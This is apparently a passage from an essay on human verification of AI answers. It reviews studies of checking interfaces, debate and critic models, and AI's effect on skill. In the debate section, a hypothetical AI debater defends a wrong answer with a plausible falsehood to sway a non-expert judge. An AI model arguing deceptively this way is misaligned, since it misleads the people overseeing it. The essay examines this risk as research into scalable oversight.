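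This pattern could still arise because people give up on difficult solutions. The researchers could record whether each person looked at both of the conflicting parts, and pay people for correct verdicts to give them a reason to try. They could also ask half of the second group to remember a string of digits while checking. If working memory is the limit, remembering the digits should make people miss more non-local errors, especially people with low working memory capacity. If missed errors of both kinds increased equally, the digits were probably just a distraction.

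If the digits made no difference, a supporter of the theory might reply that the solutions were too easy. To prevent this, the researchers would have to state beforehand how many elements, or how much slowing in the first group, they expect to overload someone with a given score on the memory test. They might set that level wrong, since no existing instrument measures where overload begins. A second study could then test a revised level on new solutions, much as Sweller and his colleagues tested their revised geometry examples.

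## Aids for checking and their effect on later skill

Designers of AI systems can try to make answers easier to check without knowing exactly where overload begins. Based on cognitive load theory, they could, for example, split a solution into steps or put each claim next to its source. If people find more errors when an aid lowers their load, load was probably part of the problem, though the aid may have worked just by getting them to look. An aid might also make people trust wrong answers more, and people who always have help with checking may never build the schemas they need to check without it.

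### One solution in four layouts

A bathroom floor is ten 6-inch tiles wide and twenty long. The width is 60 inches, or 5 feet, and the length is 120 inches, or 10 feet, so the floor covers 50 square feet. Suppose an AI system converts only the width to feet and multiplies 5 by 120 to get 600.

Showing a solution one step at a time lowers intrinsic load because checking a single step is an easier task, with fewer elements to consider, than checking the whole solution. If the screen also keeps a running list of values (width 5 feet, length 120 inches), the checker doesn't have to remember them or hunt for them, which cuts extraneous load. A diagram can also connect each value to the calculation that uses it with a line, so that she can see which parts to compare.

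In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested these ideas on 125 students at two American universities, using grade-school problems like the bathroom problem. Each student judged ten AI-generated solutions in one of four layouts and had to name the faulty step in any solution that seemed wrong.

| Layout | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
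|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code-like lines with a list of values | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph linking values and calculations | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students did significantly better with each of the new layouts than with plain text. The new layouts didn't differ significantly from one another, and no two layouts differed significantly in the time students took.

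Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. We therefore can't tell careful students from suspicious ones by their verdicts, and we can learn little about false alarms from this experiment. The results for finding faulty steps are more convincing, because a student who was merely suspicious would have had to guess which of four to seven steps was wrong. Zhou and colleagues also report the same test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is probably a copying mistake, but their comparisons between pairs of layouts don't have this problem.

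It is less clear that the layouts worked by reducing load. Zhou and colleagues used response time as a stand-in for effort, and it barely changed. Sweller expects layout to matter mainly when the material is demanding, but all the students had taken a mathematics course beyond high school, so the arithmetic should have been easy. The students rated the new layouts as more engaging, so they may have looked at more of the steps. Every new layout also had a side panel with the problem and a summary, and gave each quantity its own colour. Any of these features could have produced the improvement.

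Someone who checks a solution one step at a time can approve it even though its steps conflict, as with the two lines about the car that used 17 m/s in different senses. Splitting a solution into steps exposes such an error only if each step states what it takes from the earlier ones. For example, a reader can spot the mistake in "multiply the width in feet by the length in inches" without seeing the other steps, but not in "multiply 5 by 120".

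A list of values helps only if its labels are right, and an AI system that has confused inches with feet may well write "length: 120 feet". The code-like layout repeated the AI system's own values, including any mistakes. Actually running the code would have corrected the arithmetic but not a wrong formula. Some students may also have struggled with the notation. Only 57% gave a neutral or positive rating to the way this layout presented the steps, compared with 97% for the graph.

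A graph may leave out the one connection that matters, particularly if an AI system draws it. Other researchers have let people edit the graph as well as read it. *Vis-CoT* (Pather, 2025) describes a system in which users remove faulty branches of a model's reasoning and add their own premises. Final answers were up to 24 percentage points more accurate than without this interaction, and users reported more trust in the system. More trust is an improvement only when the reasoning is right, so it doesn't show how many errors users caught. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that people could quickly spot and interrupt mistaken output when a model's reasoning was shown as a tree of topics. The study had 16 participants, too few to estimate how many mistakes people would miss with such a display.

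### Evidence beside the claim

Checking a factual claim usually means remembering it while searching for a source. Placing the relevant passage next to the claim removes this extraneous load. The passage may also tell the checker something she didn't know, so if checking improves, we can't tell whether the earlier difficulty came from load or missing knowledge.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had online participants check the facts in 1,918 sentences that the AI model Gemini had written in reply to users. The participants were not selected for skill at checking facts. Working alone, they judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly. A second AI system, which searched the web before giving a verdict, judged 87.7% correctly.

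Jain and colleagues ran this system up to 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the system was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts for these sentences and the system's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see evidence the system found, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. This gain of two percentage points came entirely from the 280 sentences people judged, so they got about 38 more of those right.

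The researchers tested ten versions of this help. Search results and quoted passages improved people's verdicts when the system was right and didn't worsen them when it was wrong. When the system also displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much. An explanation may lower cognitive load even more than a quotation does, because it states how the evidence bears on the claim, which the checker was supposed to judge.

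Even a visual link between a claim and its source can make people less critical. *HoT* (2025) highlights facts in a question and the places where the answer uses them. Sixty-three students each checked ten answers, and the highlights made them faster but more inclined to believe an answer was right. *HoT* estimates that highlights would still improve accuracy overall, because language models are usually right.

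Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right. Without highlights, a checker accepts 81 of the right answers and catches seven of the ten wrong ones, so she judges 88 answers correctly. With highlights, she accepts 86 of the right answers and catches five of the wrong ones, so she judges 91 correctly but misses five errors instead of three. That trade might be acceptable when choosing a restaurant, but not when checking a drug dose.

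The evidence that Jain and colleagues gave participants also stopped improving their verdicts as they got better at the task, and some of the more leading kinds of help made their verdicts worse. This resembles the expertise reversal effect, though the participants had practised checking facts in general and hadn't become experts on the subject of each sentence.

### Highlighting what is doubtful

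Another way to reduce the search is to mark the passages most likely to be wrong, so that the checker can concentrate on a few sentences instead of a whole page. *HoT* cites research from 2019 which found that good highlights reduced the time and effort needed to classify texts, while poor ones made people less accurate.

*SpanUQ* (2026) describes how to estimate, from patterns inside a language model, how uncertain the model is about each stretch of its answer. The paper warns that when uncertain text is highlighted, a reader may assume somebody has checked the rest. The risk is greatest when a model confidently repeats the same false claim every time, because methods based on consistency then treat the claim as certain. If an AI system always gives gravity as 8.9 m/s² instead of about 9.8, the number won't be highlighted, and a reader who doesn't know the right value will have even less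 reason to question it.

Highlighting only low-confidence sentences could leave many mistakes unflagged. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking system made about 236 mistaken judgements. Mistakes were much more common among the 280 low-confidence sentences, so low confidence was a useful warning, but those sentences contained only about 111 of the mistakes. A person who reviewed only those sentences would have missed the other mistakes, about 125, which is more than half.

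*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents a tool that combines automatic checks of logic and facts with a diagram of the model's reasoning. To avoid giving its flags too much authority, the tool treats each one as a suggestion with evidence attached, and it sends ambiguous or probably wrong steps to the user. She can then disagree with a flag, but the tool can't draw her attention to an error that the automatic checks have missed.

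### Making people stop and think

All of these aids try to make checking easier, whereas a forcing function requires people to think about an AI answer before they can accept it. For example, a program might require a doctor to enter a diagnosis before it shows its own. Forcing functions are meant to stop people from checking too little, and they would normally add work. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing functions reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, but the most effective ones often frustrated people.

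Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared forcing functions for AI plans, the lists of steps that many AI systems now propose before they start work. In an online experiment, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks. One task involved 971 words of product reviews, a six-step plan for analysing them and a 521-word draft. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, and the drafts for those tasks followed the faulty plans.

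Before giving a final opinion, one group had to choose a step and identify what the AI system had assumed in proposing it. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed outputs, and those who considered what might change accepted the most (p = 0.008). No other difference in overreliance was statistically significant, so neither exercise was clearly better than the "Proceed" button. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most.

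Their more detailed statistical model appears to contradict this conclusion. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the odds of an accurate judgement were only 0.45 times as high in the assumptions group as in the control group (p = 0.002). But in the same model, people did better on the tasks with errors, where the raw scores were lower, and more open-minded people did worse. These results would all make sense if the model had counted inaccurate judgements instead of accurate ones. If so, looking for assumptions did help more than the button; if not, it made people's judgements less accurate. The report of the experiment doesn't make clear which kind of judgement the model counted.

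The groups' ratings of their cognitive load didn't differ significantly (p = 0.39). This is somewhat reassuring about whether forcing functions overload people, but it doesn't show that the loads were equal. Each rating averaged several NASA scales, so a rise on one scale could hide a fall on another. The ratings from White and colleagues' students also barely changed, although the students' slower reactions suggested a heavier load. When Ghosh and colleagues asked about the exercises themselves, people rated looking for assumptions as less mentally demanding than doing both exercises.

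Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the exercises might help. Five had concentrated on the draft at first, and the exercises led people back to the plan and the source documents. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing how to begin checking it. When prompted about assumptions, this person noticed that the plan seemed to rely on information that the source didn't contain. The specific question gave the participant a starting point, which people without a schema tend to lack.

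People's opinions were a poor guide to what worked. They rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, but it didn't prevent overreliance significantly better than the button did.

### Critics and debates

A non-expert may not know which lines of a forty-line calculation to compare. A second AI system could report, for example, that line 3 treats 17 m/s as a final speed while line 30 treats it as an average. The non-expert would then have to examine only those two lines.

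In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite verdicts on a solution before a human judge, and each tries to expose the weakest point in the other's case. In principle, the argument narrows from the whole solution to one disputed step that the judge can assess, even if she couldn't have found it herself.

Both methods reduce the number of things a judge must relate to each other, but she may still lack the knowledge to evaluate what is left. Suppose the system defending the wrong answer replies that a steadily accelerating car has the same average and final speed, which is false but may sound reasonable to a judge who has never studied mechanics. The critic could answer that a car speeding up steadily from 0 to 10 m/s was going slower than 10 m/s until the end, so it can't have averaged 10 m/s. The judge can follow that argument without a schema for mechanics.

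Debate should therefore work well when a simple demonstration of this kind can show the truth. Otherwise, the judge may not check the answer and instead side with whoever argues better, and hearing both sides may make her more confident.

Evidence from human judges is mixed. Jain and colleagues summarise work in which CriticGPT, an AI model that finds flaws in other models' output, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. They also report that debate has helped only when the debaters knew something the judge didn't, such as the contents of a text the judge couldn't see.

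A non-expert's lack of schemas is only partly like not having read a text. A judge will usually understand the crucial sentence of a story when a debater quotes it, but quoting the crucial line of a proof may not help her understand the proof. Debate's success when the text is hidden from the judge is therefore evidence that it can supply missing information, but weaker evidence that it can make up for missing expertise.

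Jain and colleagues' 2025 experiments bear on the risk of persuasion, even though they did not include a debate, because an AI system's explanation is an argument for one side. People relied too much on the explanations and verdicts, and did better with the evidence alone. In earlier studies cited in the paper, explanations that contrasted an AI answer with an alternative made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. Hearing about an alternative may thus make people more doubtful without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

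Researchers could test for persuasion by sometimes giving the stronger debater the wrong side. Judges' accuracy should fall a lot if they follow the better speaker, but only a little if they mostly follow the evidence. Researchers could also measure judges' cognitive load, because debates may not make the task easier when judges have to read two arguments in addition to the solution.

### Offloading and outsourcing

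Jain and colleagues' participants improved with practice, so checking can itself teach people to check. An AI system that does most of the work may take that practice away. Klein and Klein, in *The extended hollowed mind*, argue that this can become a vicious circle, in which people who get ready answers skip the effort that builds knowledge, can't evaluate later answers without that knowledge, and so rely on the AI system even more. They present a theory and no new data, and they make an exception for one-off jobs, such as fixing a single software bug, where the person may not need lasting knowledge.

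The educational psychologist Paul Kirschner drew a related distinction in 2026 between cognitive offloading and cognitive outsourcing. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) explains the distinction with cognitive load theory. Offloading means using a tool to reduce extraneous load, which leaves more working memory for the problem, while outsourcing means letting the tool handle the intrinsic load too, so the person never does the thinking that would build a schema.

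A programmer who knows how her program should store enrolments and asks an AI system only for the exact syntax is offloading, while a beginner who asks for "a page where students can enrol" and pastes in the result is outsourcing. Sankaranarayanan argues that beginners are particularly at risk of outsourcing because they can't yet distinguish syntax from logic.

The distinction is helpful but hard to apply while someone is working. The beginner might read the pasted code carefully afterwards and learn a lot from it, in which case the AI system has given her a worked example. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of AI in cancer diagnosis, makes the related point that good performance with AI help doesn't show whether a person has learned anything. To find that out, researchers have to test the person without the help.

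### Repairing code without the AI

Sankaranarayanan studied 78 novice programmers, mostly students, who spent up to 90 minutes building a web page for choosing courses. They knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the software framework they had to use. A third worked by hand, and a third had unrestricted help from the AI model Claude. The rest could also use Claude, but they had to explain how its code worked before adding it. A second AI model graded each explanation from 1 to 5 and asked guiding questions if the grade was below 3.

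Everyone then lost access to AI, and Sankaranarayanan inserted a bug into their programs. The code no longer waited for the database to confirm an enrolment before showing the course on the student's list, so a course could appear and then vanish when the user refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to find the cause and fix it.

| | By hand | Unrestricted AI | AI with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
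| Average score on tests of the web page | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Average time building it | 88 minutes | 48 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Later repaired the bug | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

The two AI groups built pages of about the same quality, but far fewer people with unrestricted help could repair them. Sankaranarayanan calls the gap between what a program does and what its owner understands "epistemic debt". The paper calculates this debt by subtracting the percentage of people who repaired the bug from the average test score. For unrestricted AI this gives 92.4 − 23.1 = 69.3, but the two percentages measure different things, so it is hard to say what 69.3 means.

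The explanation requirement may have helped less broadly than the main result suggests. The group that had to explain its code was always asked how the code handled "state updates", and the bug was in a state update. One sample explanation that earned a passing grade even described the instruction to wait for the database, which Sankaranarayanan later removed. So the group had practised thinking about what later went wrong. Of its members who fixed the bug, 64% said they knew where to look only because of the requirement. A bug in the page's search box would have been a fairer test of whether they understood the program as a whole.

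The group that worked by hand isn't an ideal comparison either. When time ran out, it had met only 42% of the requirements, so its members probably had less code to search, and some may not have had a working enrolment feature to repair. The two AI groups are easier to compare because both had finished their pages, although the people who gave explanations spent 16 minutes longer. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the delay itself might have contributed.

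The six people with unrestricted AI who repaired the bug had asked Claude for explanations an average of 4.2 times while building the page, compared with 0.4 times for those who failed. Asking may have helped them understand the code, or people who already understood more may have asked better questions.

The repair task is close to checking but easier in one important way, because participants knew there was a bug and could see what it did. Somebody checking new AI-generated code first has to notice that something is wrong. Participants also did the repair immediately after building, so the experiment doesn't show what they would remember a month later.

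### Learning a new library

More experienced programmers can have the same trouble with unfamiliar material. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic, which supported the research, describes them as mostly junior.

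People with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67% (p = 0.010). If scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person without AI would outscore a randomly chosen person with it about 70% of the time. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.391). The largest gap was in questions about debugging, the part of the quiz closest to checking. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own.

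The theory doesn't straightforwardly predict this result. Sweller found that beginners learn more from studying a finished solution than from working one out, and the assistant could supply finished solutions on request, so the theory suggests that the AI group should have done better. The participants were experienced programmers, who may have already known enough to benefit from solving the problems themselves. They may also not have studied the solutions closely enough to learn from them, because the researchers had told them to finish as fast as they could.

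Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they used the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
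| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33% on the quiz, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. The two people who scored highest obtained finished code and then asked about it, which is similar to studying a worked example. Those who had the assistant repeatedly fix or check their code scored lowest, although they took the longest. If that pattern holds up, it is a warning about relying on AI to find errors, because people who do so may get little practice at finding errors themselves.

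The groups are tiny, though, and people chose how to use the assistant. Some may have asked it to fix their code because they were already struggling. An experiment would have to assign people to these ways of working, as Sankaranarayanan did with explanations.

The AI group found the coding tasks easier than the other group did and reported learning less. They seem to have been partly aware that the help had reduced their learning. Such awareness can help people protect themselves, since a person who knows she has learned little about a library has a reason to ask someone else to check her code.

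### Lasting skill

According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI can improve people's immediate performance while leaving their later unaided ability unchanged or lower. The outcome varies a lot with how people interact with the AI system. The paper doesn't argue that AI is already eroding skills on a large scale. Controlled studies can measure learning but cover few people, and the records of AI use that cover many people don't show what they have learned.

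People also sometimes keep their gains when an aid is unavailable. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that call-centre workers were still faster during AI outages than they had been before they had AI. They may have learned to write good replies by seeing many of them. But a worker can remember useful replies without getting better at noticing a wrong one, and speed doesn't measure that skill.

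Researchers would have to test later checking skill separately. They could assign people to learn a subject by hand, with unrestricted AI, or with AI that requires explanations, and bring them back a month later. Everyone would judge the same AI answers, some right and some wrong, without knowing how many contained errors. Half of each group could have an aid, such as evidence beside each claim. If learning with AI had left people with fewer schemas, they should miss more errors without the aid than people who learned by hand. The results with the aid would show how much of that loss it can make up.
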